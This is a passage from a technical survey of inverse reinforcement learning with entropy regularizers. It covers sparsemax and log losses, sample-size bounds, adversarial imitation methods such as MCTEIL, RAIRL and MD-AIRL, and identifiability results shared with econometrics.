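L = log Σ_b exp(Q(b)) − Q(a) = −log π(a),

which is the ordinary log loss. Minimizing it is the same as maximizing the likelihood.

For Tsallis entropy with q = 2 and λ = 1, the conjugate derived earlier for sparse MDPs gives

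L = ½ Σ_b (Q(b)² − τ²) + ½ − Q(a),

where the sum runs over the actions in use and τ is the sparsemax threshold. This is the sparsemax loss, which Martins and Astudillo had proposed for classifiers. It is zero if the observed action leads every other action by at least 1. The log loss is always positive, which is why no finite softmax values fit a demonstrator who always takes the same action.

Averaging the loss over many observations gives Ω*(Q) − ⟨p, Q⟩, where p now contains the observed frequencies. If we can choose the action values freely, the average loss is smallest when the fitted policy equals p. This minimum is the entropy of the frequencies. For example, with Tsallis entropy and frequencies of (0.75, 0.25, 0), it is 0.1875.

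### When the demonstrator takes an excluded action

The matching loss coincides with the log loss only for Shannon entropy and the closely related KL penalty. Blondel and colleagues stress that for other entropies, minimizing the Fenchel–Young loss is generally not the same as maximizing the likelihood. The difference is greatest when the observed action lies outside the policy's support.

In the running example, with Q = (2, 1.5, 0) and λ = 1, the sparsemax policy is (0.75, 0.25, 0). The table compares four losses for each action we might observe.

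| Observed action | Log loss, softmax policy | Log loss, sparse policy | Half the squared error, sparse policy | Sparsemax loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.555 | 0.288 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 1.055 | 1.386 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| 3 | 2.555 | infinite | 0.8125 | 2.0625 |

The sparse policy gives the third action zero probability, so observing it once makes the likelihood of the whole record zero, however well the policy predicts everything else. The squared error instead responds too little, staying at 0.8125 even if we lower the third action's value from 0 to −10, because the policy does not change. The same change raises the sparsemax loss from 2.0625 to 12.0625, so its gradient still shows which way to correct the values. At Q = (2, 1.5, 0) that gradient is (0.75, 0.25, −1), the fitted policy minus the observation.

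For the third action, the sparsemax loss exceeds the squared-error loss by 1.25, which is that action's multiplier ν. This difference is the part missing from O'Donoghue's inequality. The squared-error loss is the Bregman divergence for this regularizer, and the sparsemax loss is the full shortfall.

The choice of loss can greatly affect the estimate. Suppose the reward is a weight θ times a feature with values 2, 1.5 and 0 for three actions. The true weight is 1, and the demonstrator follows the sparsemax policy. In 100 recorded decisions, the first action appears 75 times, the second 24 times and the third once, because of a slip or a recording error. If θ is 0.286 or more, the policy never takes the third action, so the likelihood of the data is zero. Maximum likelihood therefore gives θ = 0.278 and the policy (0.565, 0.426, 0.009), which fits the other 99 decisions poorly. The sparsemax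 loss gives θ = 0.88 and the policy (0.72, 0.28, 0).

The matching loss does not completely remove the effect of slips. If each action has its own free value, both methods reproduce the observed frequencies exactly. The inferred gap between the first and third actions is then 0.74, although the true gap is 2. Without the single slip, we would have correctly concluded that the gap was at least about 0.75.

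### Likelihood and shortfall along a trajectory

In sequential problems, the shortfall and the likelihood can differ even under Shannon entropy. By the Bellman equation, the losses along one trajectory add up to

Σₜ γᵗ [V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ,aₜ)] = V(s₀) − Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) + Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹ (V(sₜ₊₁) − E[V(sₜ₊₁)]),

where each expectation is over the next state, given the current state and action. The left side is the sum of the Fenchel–Young losses of the observed actions, which for Shannon entropy is λ times the discounted log loss. The first two terms on the right are the shortfall, apart from a term that does not depend on the reward. The last sum measures luck, meaning how much better or worse the next states were than expected.

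Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) use the undiscounted form of this identity for Shannon entropy and tasks of fixed length. Luck averages to zero over unlimited data and is always zero when transitions are deterministic, so in those cases maximizing the likelihood and minimizing the shortfall give the same reward. With random transitions and finite data, they generally give different rewards. The shortfall is still convex in the reward, but the log loss is generally not, so a search for the maximum-likelihood reward can get stuck at a local optimum.

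### Maximum entropy as a guard against the worst case

We can also interpret the matching loss without assuming anything about the demonstrator's goals. Suppose a forecaster must announce a probability for each action and knows only the demonstrator's average features. An opponent, conventionally called Nature, then chooses the true probabilities, which must produce those same averages. The forecaster tries to minimize the worst-case expected loss.

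*Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) shows that if the forecaster is scored by log loss, the best forecast is the distribution with the highest Shannon entropy among those with the right feature averages. The paper credits this result to Topsøe. In that distribution, the logarithm of each probability is a constant plus a weighted sum of the features. Its expected log loss therefore depends only on the average features and is the same whatever Nature chooses. Any other forecast does worse when Nature chooses the maximum-entropy distribution itself.

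Grünwald and Dawid extend the result to other losses. They define the entropy of a distribution P as the lowest expected loss that a forecaster who knows P can achieve. Under regularity conditions, maximizing this entropy gives the forecast with the best worst case. One example is the Brier score, half the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome:

½ Σ_b (1[b = a] − p(b))².

A forecaster who knows P gets the best expected score by announcing P. That score is ½(1 − Σ P(b)²), which is Tsallis entropy with q = 2 and k = ½. For other differentiable regularizers, the matching score is the negative of the reward t that Jeon and colleagues derived, with t computed from the forecast instead of the demonstrator's policy.

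The earlier single decision has feature values 2, 1.5 and 0 and an average of 1.875. The maximum-Tsallis forecast is (0.75, 0.25, 0), and its expected Brier score is at most 0.1875, whatever Nature does. If Nature moves some probability to the third action, it must also move some from the second action to the first to keep the average at 1.875, and the expected score falls. The same forecast's worst-case expected log loss is infinite. The maximum-Shannon forecast, (0.768, 0.227, 0.006), has an expected log loss of 0.57 against every choice available to Nature.

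Lee and colleagues (2018, Theorem 5) extend the Brier-score result to sequential decisions and connect it to the maximum causal Tsallis entropy problem. As printed, however, their theorem places the feature constraint on the forecaster's policy and lets Nature choose any policy. In Grünwald and Dawid's game, the constraint applies only to Nature, and the forecaster satisfies it as a result of playing optimally.

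The difference can change the answer. If the average feature is 1.3 in the same single decision, the maximum-Tsallis policy is (0.385, 0.354, 0.262). Under the printed constraint, the best forecast is (0.44, 0.28, 0.28), which has a worst-case score of 0.395, compared with 0.409 for the maximum-Tsallis policy. The proof by Lee and colleagues drops the feature constraint and ends by maximizing entropy over all policies, which would give the uniform policy. If we place the constraint on Nature throughout, the same steps lead to the maximum causal Tsallis entropy problem, so the theorem's conclusion holds with this correction.

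In this interpretation, the regularizer expresses how the analyst wants to score predictions. That can justify using the fitted policy as a forecast, but it gives no reason to think that the weights θ describe what the demonstrator wants. Grünwald and Dawid do not advocate the approach and warn that all minimax methods have problems.

### How many demonstrations are enough

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a sample size that applies to any convex regularizer. The reward is a weighted sum of d features (d here is a number, not an occupancy measure). No feature exceeds R in absolute value, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. The analyst minimizes the shortfall computed from

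N = ⌈ (32R²/ε²) · log(2d/δ) ⌉

independent demonstrations, each about log(ε/(8R))/log γ steps long. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's regularized return under the true reward is then within ε of the demonstrator's, where both returns are multiplied by 1 − γ.

The bound holds because the loss in return is at most twice the largest error in any feature's average. By Hoeffding's inequality, N demonstrations keep the sampling error below ε/4 for all d features at once. The required trajectory length makes the truncation error small enough that the total error stays below ε/2.

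With R = 1, d = 20, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 21,391 demonstrations, which must be 42 steps long if γ = 0.9. Using 2,000 features instead of 20 would raise the number of demonstrations only to 36,128, but reducing ε to 0.01 would raise it to about 2.1 million. The number of states and actions does not matter, and neither does λ.

This guarantee concerns the policy's return and does not imply that the learned reward is close to the true one. If Ω = 0, the guarantee may not apply to every policy that is optimal for the learned reward, because that reward could be zero, which makes every policy optimal.

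If F is strongly convex with constant L, we also get a guarantee about behavior, because the learned and true occupancy measures differ by at most √(2ε/L). For Shannon entropy, the paper bounds the difference between the policies directly. The absolute differences between the learned and true action probabilities, summed over actions and averaged over the demonstrator's states, are at most √(2ε/λ). At λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.45, and the largest possible value is 2. To guarantee a bound of 0.1, we would need ε = 0.005 and about 8.6 million demonstrations. Similarly, for Tsallis entropy with q = 2, O'Donoghue's inequality implies that the squared distance between the policies, averaged over the states that the learned policy visits, is at most 2ε/λ.

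Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) also bound the number of demonstrations needed to make the demonstrator's shortfall under the learned reward at most ε̂. The bound again grows as 1/ε̂². Their two-demonstrator guarantees for new environments multiply ε̂ by a large constant, so the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy there grows with the square of that constant.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove a faster rate for Shannon entropy. The excess KL divergence between the demonstrator's trajectories and the learned ones shrinks at rate 1/n, the same rate they give for squared errors in the weights. Halving this error takes about twice as many demonstrations, whereas halving ε in the older bound takes four times as many. The rate improves because the shortfall grows with the square of the weight error near its minimum, so a weight error of order 1/√n causes a shortfall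 of order 1/n. With deterministic transitions and a correct reward model, the squared weight error is of order λd/n, and no estimator can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. With random transitions, it remains open whether any method is both statistically optimal and fast to compute.

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, instead estimate the policy first, by penalized maximum likelihood, and then choose the smallest reward, in mean square, that is compatible with it. Their data are N consecutive steps of one long trajectory. If the class of candidate policies is simple enough and contains the true one, the policy's KL error and the squared reward error both fall roughly as 1/N. The rate is slower if we assume only that the action values vary smoothly with the state. For smoothness β and an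 m-dimensional state space, the squared reward error falls as N^(−2β/(2β+m)), up to logarithmic factors, and their lower bound has the same exponent. With β = 2 and m = 4, this is 1/√N. The reward error is measured relative to the smallest compatible reward, which may differ from the true reward by potential shaping.

Neither of these faster results covers sparse policies. Belomestny and colleagues require every candidate policy to give each action at least a fixed positive probability. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour require the curvature of the loss to change gradually with the weights, and they leave other regularizers to future work. The curvature of the sparsemax loss jumps whenever an action enters or leaves the support, and the loss is flat where the observed action leads all others by more than λ, so their proof would not apply unchanged.

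## Learning algorithms and what their experiments showed

The methods described so far mostly work on a table of states and actions, or on a weighted sum of chosen features. A walking robot has continuous states and actions, and the learner usually has no model of how the robot responds to its motors. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers published three algorithms for such problems that combine neural networks with regularizers other than Shannon entropy. All three build on the adversarial scheme of Ho and Ermon, in which a classifier called the discriminator is trained to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's, while the learner is trained to make the two indistinguishable.

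Imitation and reward recovery need separate tests. An algorithm imitates well if its policy behaves like the expert. It recovers a usable reward if a new agent trained only on the learned reward also behaves like the expert. None of the three papers includes the harder test of retraining under changed dynamics.

### MCTEIL: a discriminator with a Tsallis bonus

Lee and colleagues (2018) built MCTEIL on the maximum causal Tsallis entropy problem. It solves

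min_π max_D E_π[log D(s,a)] + E_πE[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λW(π),

where D(s,a) is the discriminator's probability that a pair came from the learner, and W is the discounted Tsallis entropy with q = 2 and k = ½. The input is a set of demonstrations. Starting from an untrained policy and discriminator, the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Adjust D to raise log D on the learner's pairs and log(1 − D) on the expert's.
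3. Improve the policy with a standard reinforcement learning method, using −log D as the reward and λW as a bonus.

(The paper's printed listing has log D in step 3, which would reward the learner for giving itself away. The accompanying text has the correct sign.)

The bonus moves the learned policy away from the expert's. Suppose the expert makes a single decision with probabilities (0.75, 0.25, 0). The solution is (0.632, 0.368, 0) at λ = 1 and (0.732, 0.268, 0) at λ = 0.1. A small λ gives better imitation but makes the learned reward, −log D, nearly constant. At λ = 0.1, the reward is 0.71 for the first action and 0.66 for the second.

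### The sparse mixture density network

With continuous actions, the policy is a probability density. A Gaussian density has only one peak, so it cannot represent an expert who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. A mixture density network can, because it outputs the weights, means and covariances of K Gaussians:

π(a|s) = Σᵢ wᵢ(s) N(a; μᵢ(s), Σᵢ(s)).

Mixture density networks usually compute the mixture weights with softmax. MCTEIL uses sparsemax, which can give zero weight to components that are unnecessary in a given state.

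The Tsallis entropy of this policy has a closed form because it depends only on the integral of π². Squaring the mixture gives products of pairs of Gaussians, and the integral of each product is itself the value of a Gaussian density. The entropy in a state is therefore

½ ( 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ N(μᵢ; μⱼ, Σᵢ + Σⱼ) ).

Shannon entropy contains the logarithm of the whole mixture, which does not split into terms for pairs of components, so in practice the learner estimates the entropy from sampled actions.

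The terms for different components shrink as their means move apart, so the bonus discourages the network from giving several components nearly the same mean. Lee and colleagues describe the entropy as proportional to the distance between the means, but it levels off as the distance grows. For two equally weighted one-dimensional Gaussians with standard deviation 0.5, the entropy is 0.218 when the means coincide, 0.356 when they are 2 apart, and 0.359 when they are 4 apart.

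Sparsemax can remove most of the Gaussian components in a sparse mixture density network, but the resulting policy is still not sparse. Each remaining Gaussian has positive density everywhere, so the policy gives every action positive density.

### Testing MCTEIL

In the first experiment, a point moved on a plane with four attracting and four repelling locations. Lee and colleagues trained an expert with their earlier sparse-MDP method and recorded 300 demonstrations. They compared MCTEIL with "soft GAIL", an adversarial learner that uses softmax mixture weights and a Shannon entropy bonus. Both earned similar returns, which is unsurprising because an agent can earn a high return by always going to the same attractor. With the same number of components, MCTEIL reached more of the attractors than soft GAIL. By the end of training, MCTEIL had learned all four routes, while several of soft GAIL's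 components had collapsed onto the same route.

The second experiment used four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: the running HalfCheetah, the two-legged Walker2d, the four-legged Ant, and a reaching arm. Each run gave the learner 4, 11, 18 or 25 demonstrations and used one of three random seeds. As the number of demonstrations grew, MCTEIL earned the highest average return on every task except Walker2d, where soft GAIL matched it. On the reaching arm, MCTEIL was best at every number of demonstrations, while the original adversarial method, with a single Gaussian, did worse than directly copying the expert's actions.

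These results do not isolate the effect of the regularizer. MCTEIL differs from soft GAIL in its entropy, its mixture weights, and its use of exact entropy instead of sample estimates. The closed form also holds for softmax weights, so a softmax mixture with a Tsallis bonus would have separated the effects of the first two changes, but the paper does not include that comparison. The policy network clearly mattered, because the two mixture methods consistently outperformed the other two despite using different entropies. Lee and colleagues chose the number of components for each mixture method by exhaustive search. They did not test whether a new agent could learn from the discriminator's reward.

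### RAIRL: a discriminator that learns a reward

Jeon and colleagues designed RAIRL to end with a specific reward, the function t that they derived from the expert's policy. Their discriminator is

D(s,a) = σ( r(s,a) − t(s,a;π) ), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

where r is the reward network, π is the learner's current policy, and D is now the probability that the pair came from the expert. Each iteration has three steps:

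1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Adjust r so that D better separates the expert's pairs from the learner's.
3. Improve the policy on the reward r with regularizer Ω, using an actor-critic method, which trains a value network alongside the policy.

With Shannon entropy and λ = 1, t is log π and RAIRL becomes AIRL, an earlier adversarial method.

To find the best r in step 2, write x = r − t for one state-action pair, and let d_E and d_π be the frequencies with which the expert and the learner visit it. The pair contributes

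d_E log σ(x) + d_π log(1 − σ(x))

to the discriminator's objective. The derivative is d_E(1 − σ(x)) − d_π σ(x), which is zero when σ(x) = d_E/(d_E + d_π), or x = log(d_E/d_π). The best reward is therefore

r̂(s,a) = t(s,a;π) + log( d_E(s,a)/d_π(s,a) ).

When the learner matches the expert, the logarithm is zero and r̂ equals the expert's t. This t exactly offsets the regularizer, so the regularizer does not pull the learner away from the expert, whereas MCTEIL's bonus does.

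Now suppose the current policy is πᵢ and the learner looks for a new policy π that maximizes the regularized return under r̂. Jeon and colleagues split this objective into

−E_π[ D_Ω(π‖πᵢ) ] − KL(d_π‖d_E).

The Bregman divergence comes from t and keeps the new policy close to the old one. The KL divergence comes from the logarithm and moves the learner's visits toward the expert's.

The split is exact only when π = πᵢ. The denominator of the logarithm contains the old policy's frequencies, so the full objective has an extra term, +KL(d_π‖d_πᵢ), which rewards moving away from the old policy. This term and its gradient are zero at πᵢ, so the split describes a short gradient step well, but not a complete optimization.

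The difference is large when λ is small. With one state and Shannon entropy, complete optimization gives a policy proportional to πᵢ(πE/πᵢ)^(1/λ). If the learner starts from the uniform policy and the expert's policy is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the learner reaches the expert's policy in one step at λ = 1. At λ = 5, it moves a fifth of the way, measured in log-probabilities. At λ = 0.1, it overshoots and takes the first action with probability 0.994. RAIRL therefore relies on the policy optimizer to take short steps when λ is small.

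### RAIRL in discrete tasks

Jeon and colleagues compared two reward networks. One could output any number for each state and action. The other, the density-based model, had the form of t. It computed a probability for each action, applied the regularizer's derivative to it, and added a term that depended only on the state.

The first experiment used a single decision among four actions, with two experts. One expert chose the actions with probabilities (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), and both the unrestricted network and the density-based model recovered t for every regularizer. The other expert's probabilities were (0, 0, 1/3, 2/3), and the unrestricted network got t wrong for the two unused actions. Once the learner imitated the expert, neither took those actions, so the network received no more data about them. The density-based model still recovered t because its probabilities had to sum to one.

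The density-based model succeeded because its structure supplied the numbers missing from the demonstrations. For unused actions, t is only an upper bound.

The next test, Bermuda World, was a navigation task on a plane. The agent started at a random point on a line and could move in eight directions. The expert headed for one of three targets, choosing nearer targets more often, and provided 1,000 demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues measured the average Bregman divergence between the agent's policy and the expert's. Both networks reached a divergence comparable to that of behavioral cloning, which learns the expert's actions by supervised learning. The adversarial method therefore gave no clear advantage in imitation.

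They then trained new agents on the learned rewards. Agents trained on the density-based model's reward came closer to the expert than those trained on the unrestricted network's reward, although the two models had imitated the expert about equally well. Good imitation does not guarantee a good reward. Values of λ above 1 also led to better rewards than λ = 1, the only value AIRL had used.

### RAIRL in continuous control

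In the MuJoCo experiments, Jeon and colleagues used 100 demonstrations per task and Tsallis regularizers with k = 1 and q = 1, 1.5 and 2. RAIRL matched the expert's return on Hopper (a one-legged robot), Walker and HalfCheetah for all three values of q. On Ant it did not reach the expert's return within 2 million steps, and the unrestricted network did much better than the density-based model, the opposite of the discrete results.

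Policies with equal returns still behaved differently. In most cases q = 2 gave the lowest Bregman divergence from the expert and q = 1 the highest, even when the divergence was measured with another value of q. Jeon and colleagues explain that with a larger q, the divergence is small only if the policy's mean and spread both closely match the expert's.

Changing q changed the regularizer's strength as well as its shape, and the difference in strength is another possible explanation. Each task used the same λ for all three values of q: 0.0001 for Hopper and HalfCheetah, and 0.000001 for Walker and Ant. At q = 2, t contains the term 2λπ(a|s), where π is a density and can be far above 1. Hopper has three joints, and the policy's standard deviation could be as low as 0.01. At that value, the peak density is about 63,000 and the term is about 13. The corresponding term under Shannon entropy,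 λ log π, is only about 0.001.

Reward recovery failed in these tasks. When Jeon and colleagues trained new agents on the learned rewards, the agents' divergence from the expert did not fall properly. They attribute this to the large variance in training caused by probability densities, which can exceed 1, unlike the probabilities of discrete actions. RAIRL could therefore produce a good policy in continuous control, but the experiments gave no evidence that the learned reward was useful without that policy.

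### MD-AIRL: averaging the estimates

An adversarial learner never has the expert's actual policy. It has an estimate based on limited demonstrations, and that estimate changes from one iteration to the next. Han, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation via Mirror Descent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, limit the effect of each estimate on the reward. Let π̂ᵢ be the estimate at iteration i and πᵢ the learner's policy. The next target policy minimizes

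ηᵢ D_Ω(π‖π̂ᵢ) + (1 − ηᵢ) D_Ω(π‖πᵢ),

where ηᵢ is a step size, and the next reward is t computed from this target. Setting the derivative to zero gives, up to a constant in each state,

∇Ω(πᵢ₊₁) = ηᵢ ∇Ω(π̂ᵢ) + (1 − ηᵢ) ∇Ω(πᵢ).

This is mirror descent, an optimization method that takes its steps in the gradients of Ω instead of in the probabilities themselves.

The update averages probabilities with Tsallis entropy at q = 2, whereas with Shannon entropy it averages their logarithms and rescales. Suppose the learner's policy is uniform over three actions, the estimate is (0.75, 0.25, 0), and η = ½. The Tsallis target is (0.542, 0.292, 0.167), while the Shannon target is (0.634, 0.366, 0). Under Shannon entropy, a single estimate that wrongly gives an action zero probability would exclude that action permanently.

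Han and colleagues prove that the updates converge even if the estimates keep fluctuating, provided that the step sizes shrink to zero and their sum is infinite. Shrinking steps average out the noise, and an infinite sum removes the influence of the starting policy. In the Tsallis case with ηᵢ = 1/i, for example, the target is the average of all the estimates so far, so if their errors are independent and average zero, the squared error falls as 1/i. Han and colleagues obtain the same rate for a general class of regularizers, with ηᵢ = 4/(i + 1). If the estimates are exact, the error falls exponentially with a suitable constant step size.

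The guarantee does not cover errors that all the estimates share. The updates converge to the policy whose ∇Ω equals the long-run average of the estimates' gradients, and this is the expert's policy only if that average is correct. If the demonstrations omit a rare maneuver, averaging will not restore it. The proof also assumes that divergences are bounded and that ∇Ω changes at most in proportion to the change in the policy. Shannon entropy violates the second condition near zero probability, so Han and colleagues restrict the allowed policies. The theorem applies to idealized updates and does not cover the neural networks that approximate them.

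In a small simulation, a smaller step size brought the learner closer to the expert. The expert's policy was a two-dimensional Gaussian, and a deliberately unstable procedure estimated it over 100 steps. With Shannon entropy, a learner that always adopted the latest estimate (a step size of 1) ended with an average divergence of 0.086 from the expert, compared with 0.007 at a step size of 0.1. With Tsallis entropy at q = 2, the same change reduced the divergence from 0.112 to 0.021.

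The full algorithm still uses adversarial training. Its inputs are the demonstrations and a schedule of step sizes, and each iteration has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Train one discriminator on states alone and another on state-action pairs. Together they yield an estimate of the expert's policy and a score for how much more often the expert visits each state.
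3. Update the reward network by the mirror-descent rule.
4. Train the policy on λ times the new reward plus the state score, with regularizer λΩ.

The algorithm outputs the policy and the combined reward. The state score helps when the learner visits the wrong states, but it is not part of t. Han and colleagues list this "impurity" of the reward as a limitation.

### Comparing MD-AIRL with RAIRL

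Han and colleagues first tested MD-AIRL and RAIRL on single decisions with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 actions, using batches of only 16 samples. They tried Shannon, Tsallis, exponential, cosine and sine regularizers. MD-AIRL had the lower average divergence in all 14 reported comparisons. With 1,000 actions and Tsallis entropy, the average divergence times the number of actions was 0.24 for MD-AIRL and 0.55 for RAIRL. With 10,000 actions, the averages were closer, at 4.21 for MD-AIRL and 4.95 for RAIRL, but MD-AIRL's results varied much less between runs. The step size in this test fell only from 2 to 0.5, so the convergence theorem for noisy estimates does not directly explain the result.

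MD-AIRL had a higher average score than RAIRL in 30 of 32 MuJoCo configurations, which varied the task, the Tsallis index q and the number of demonstrations (4 or 100). The comparison used only RAIRL's density-based model, which had done much worse than the unrestricted network on Ant in the original RAIRL paper. MD-AIRL also has a separate state discriminator, so its advantage may not come entirely from mirror descent.

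A further test added Gaussian noise to 100 demonstrations. The table shows the average scores at the higher noise level.

| Task | RAIRL, Shannon | RAIRL, Tsallis | MD-AIRL, Shannon | MD-AIRL, Tsallis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,574 | 3,576 | 3,653 | 3,701 |
| Walker2d | 2,451 | 2,435 | 3,253 | 3,094 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,217 | 4,217 | 4,337 | 4,247 |
| Ant | 3,778 | 3,660 | 4,284 | 4,127 |

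MD-AIRL scored higher than RAIRL with either regularizer, though on Hopper and HalfCheetah the gaps were small compared with the variation between runs. The choice of regularizer made less difference than the choice of algorithm. With MD-AIRL, Shannon entropy scored higher on three of the four tasks. At the lower noise level, Tsallis entropy scored higher on all four, but by less than the variation between runs.

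These policies were Gaussian, as in RAIRL's continuous experiments, so neither regularizer could produce a policy that ruled actions out. The MuJoCo results therefore provide little evidence about the main reason for choosing Tsallis entropy. Han and colleagues did not train new agents on the learned rewards, so they did not establish whether mirror descent fixes the failure Jeon and colleagues found.

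### Estimating the policy first

Adversarial training is not necessary for recovering a reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) presents GenPQR, which works from recorded transitions and follows the same two-stage approach as Hotz and Miller. To settle the free number per state that potential shaping leaves, the analyst chooses a distribution m(a|s) over actions and specifies the average reward g(s) under it. For example, m may always choose "do nothing", with a reward of zero. The method then has three steps:

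1. Train a classifier to predict the demonstrator's actions, which gives an estimate of log π(a|s).
2. Use repeated regression to solve Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ E[Σ_b m(b|s′) Q(s′,b)].
3. Return the reward r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ_b m(b|s) Q(s,b) + g(s).

Here Q is the value of following m when the reward is log π − g, so step 2 evaluates a known policy and does not search for an optimal one.

The experiments measured how close the estimated rewards were to a known reward, which is a more direct test than imitation. The simulated demonstrators had five-dimensional states and five actions, and results were averaged over 100 random seeds. With 1,000 trajectories, GenPQR's mean squared error was 0.37 when the policy was estimated by behavioral cloning and 0.63 when it was estimated by AIRL. Using AIRL's estimate of log π as the reward gave an error of 3.40, because log π is consistent with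 the behavior but doesn't satisfy the known normalization.

GenPQR also had lower error than DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns future values only from occasions when the demonstrator took one reference action. With 200 trajectories in which that action was rare, GenPQR's error was 0.91 and DeepPQR's was 2.60, although both used the same estimated policy. As the number of actions rose to 40, DeepPQR's error exceeded 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

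GenPQR still depends on Shannon entropy. The log π in step 1 comes from the softmax formula, and the method requires every action to have positive probability. Its error bound grows as the smallest action probability falls, so nearly deterministic demonstrators are difficult for it. The simulated demonstrators were softmax agents with the regularization strength the method assumed, so the experiments did not test the method with a wrong regularizer. The duality method of Chiong and colleagues is also non-adversarial and accepts other shock distributions, but its second step solves for the values of a finite set of states.

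The algebra of GenPQR extends to other regularizers. If we replace log π with t, step 3 still gives t plus potential shaping and satisfies the normalization. In the two-state example with Tsallis entropy, given the rewards for staying, the modified method returns the same rewards for moving as the linear equations did earlier. The published error bounds would not automatically carry over, because they depend on how errors in the estimated policy affect log π.

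## Whether the regularizer can be learned, and the cost of a wrong one

Every method so far takes the regularizer as given. When we don't know how the demonstrator was designed, we would like to learn the regularizer from the data too, but we cannot if we observe behavior in only one environment and place no restrictions on the reward.

This follows from the reward t that Jeon and colleagues derived. If a policy π gives every action positive probability, and Ω is any strictly convex regularizer that is differentiable at such policies, then the gradient of Ω at π is finite, so t exists and π is the only optimal policy for it. For another such regularizer Ω′, the same formula gives another reward t′ for which π is again the only optimal policy. The pairs (Ω, t) and (Ω′, t′) assign the same probability to every possible record of behavior, so no amount of data from this environment can distinguish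 them.

If an analyst fits the Tsallis index q together with an unconstrained reward, every q therefore fits such a policy equally well. Choosing the simplest combination of q and reward does not solve this problem in general. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a bias toward joint simplicity does not allow both a reward and a behavioral model to be learned from one data set.

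### The same result in econometrics

Economists had already proved a similar result, with the distribution of hidden payoff shocks in place of Ω. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, study an agent who chooses among several alternatives in two periods. Once the analyst fixes the discount factor, the shock distribution, and the current and future utility of one reference alternative, exactly one set of current utilities for the other alternatives fits the observed choice probabilities. If the analyst fixes these quantities differently, other utilities fit the data equally well.

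The proof uses Hotz and Miller's inversion, whose counterpart in a regularized MDP is ∇Ω. The argument from t also covers regularizers that have no random-utility interpretation, such as the log barrier.

The discount factor is unidentified too. Magnac and Thesmar credit Manski with showing that any dynamic model of this kind is observationally equivalent to a static one, in which the agent ignores the future. The reward t gives such a static model because it makes the value of every state zero.

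According to Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, Cao and colleagues rediscovered Magnac and Thesmar's identification condition for Shannon entropy. Economists often still assume a particular shock distribution, as *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) does. *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) leaves the distribution unspecified, so the data determine only a set of possible parameters and a set of possible predictions for new circumstances.

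### Known or restricted rewards

If we know the rewards, we can test a regularizer directly. Suppose three actions pay 3, 1 and 0 dollars, the demonstrator values money in proportion to its amount, and the observed policy is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The first action pays 3 dollars more than the third and 2 dollars more than the second, a ratio of 1.5. Given this policy, Tsallis entropy with q = 2 implies the same ratio, and λ = 10 gives the right amounts. Shannon entropy and the log barrier don't fit for any λ, because they imply ratios of 1.79 and 2.25.

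Even then, we must know what the demonstrator believes. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that treated the reward as known, 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and used it to infer the servers' beliefs about how serve direction affects their chances of winning. If the beliefs and the regularizer are both unknown, an unexpected pattern of serves could come from either.

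More often, we know only the form of the reward. With two actions, let p be the probability of the first. The value gap between them then equals the slope of Ω as a function of p. With λ = 1, this slope is log(p/(1 − p)) for Shannon entropy, 2p − 1 for Tsallis entropy with q = 2, and 1/(1 − p) − 1/p for the log barrier. Suppose the gap is an unknown weight times a known feature x, such as minutes saved, and the demonstrator takes the first action 60 percent of the time when x = 1. The regularizers then predict different probabilities at other values of x:

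| x | Log barrier | Shannon | Tsallis, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.681 | 0.692 | 0.700 |
| 4 | 0.783 | 0.835 | 0.900 |
| 6 | 0.839 | 0.919 | 1 |

Observing many values of x would reveal the slope of Ω, but only if the gap is proportional to x. If the value of saved time could be any increasing function of x, all three regularizers could fit any increasing probabilities between 0.6 and 1.

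Buchholz, Shum and Xu (2016), in *Semiparametric Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove a version of this for sequential problems with two actions. Sequential problems are harder because the shock distribution also affects the expected value of the future. In their model, the utilities are weighted sums of known functions of the state, and at least one state variable is continuous, so the choice probability covers an interval. Under their conditions, the data determine the shocks' quantile function on that interval, up to location and scale. With two actions, this quantile function is the slope of Ω. They assume the difference between the shocks can take any value, which limits the result to steep regularizers. If all the states are discrete and the shocks are continuous, the data never determine the shock distribution uniquely.

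There are other ways to restrict the problem. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a result by Chen that uses state variables that affect the current payoff but not the agent's beliefs about future utility. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) cites Matzkin's 1992 proof that binary choice models can be identified without a parametric form for the utility or the shocks.

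### Several environments

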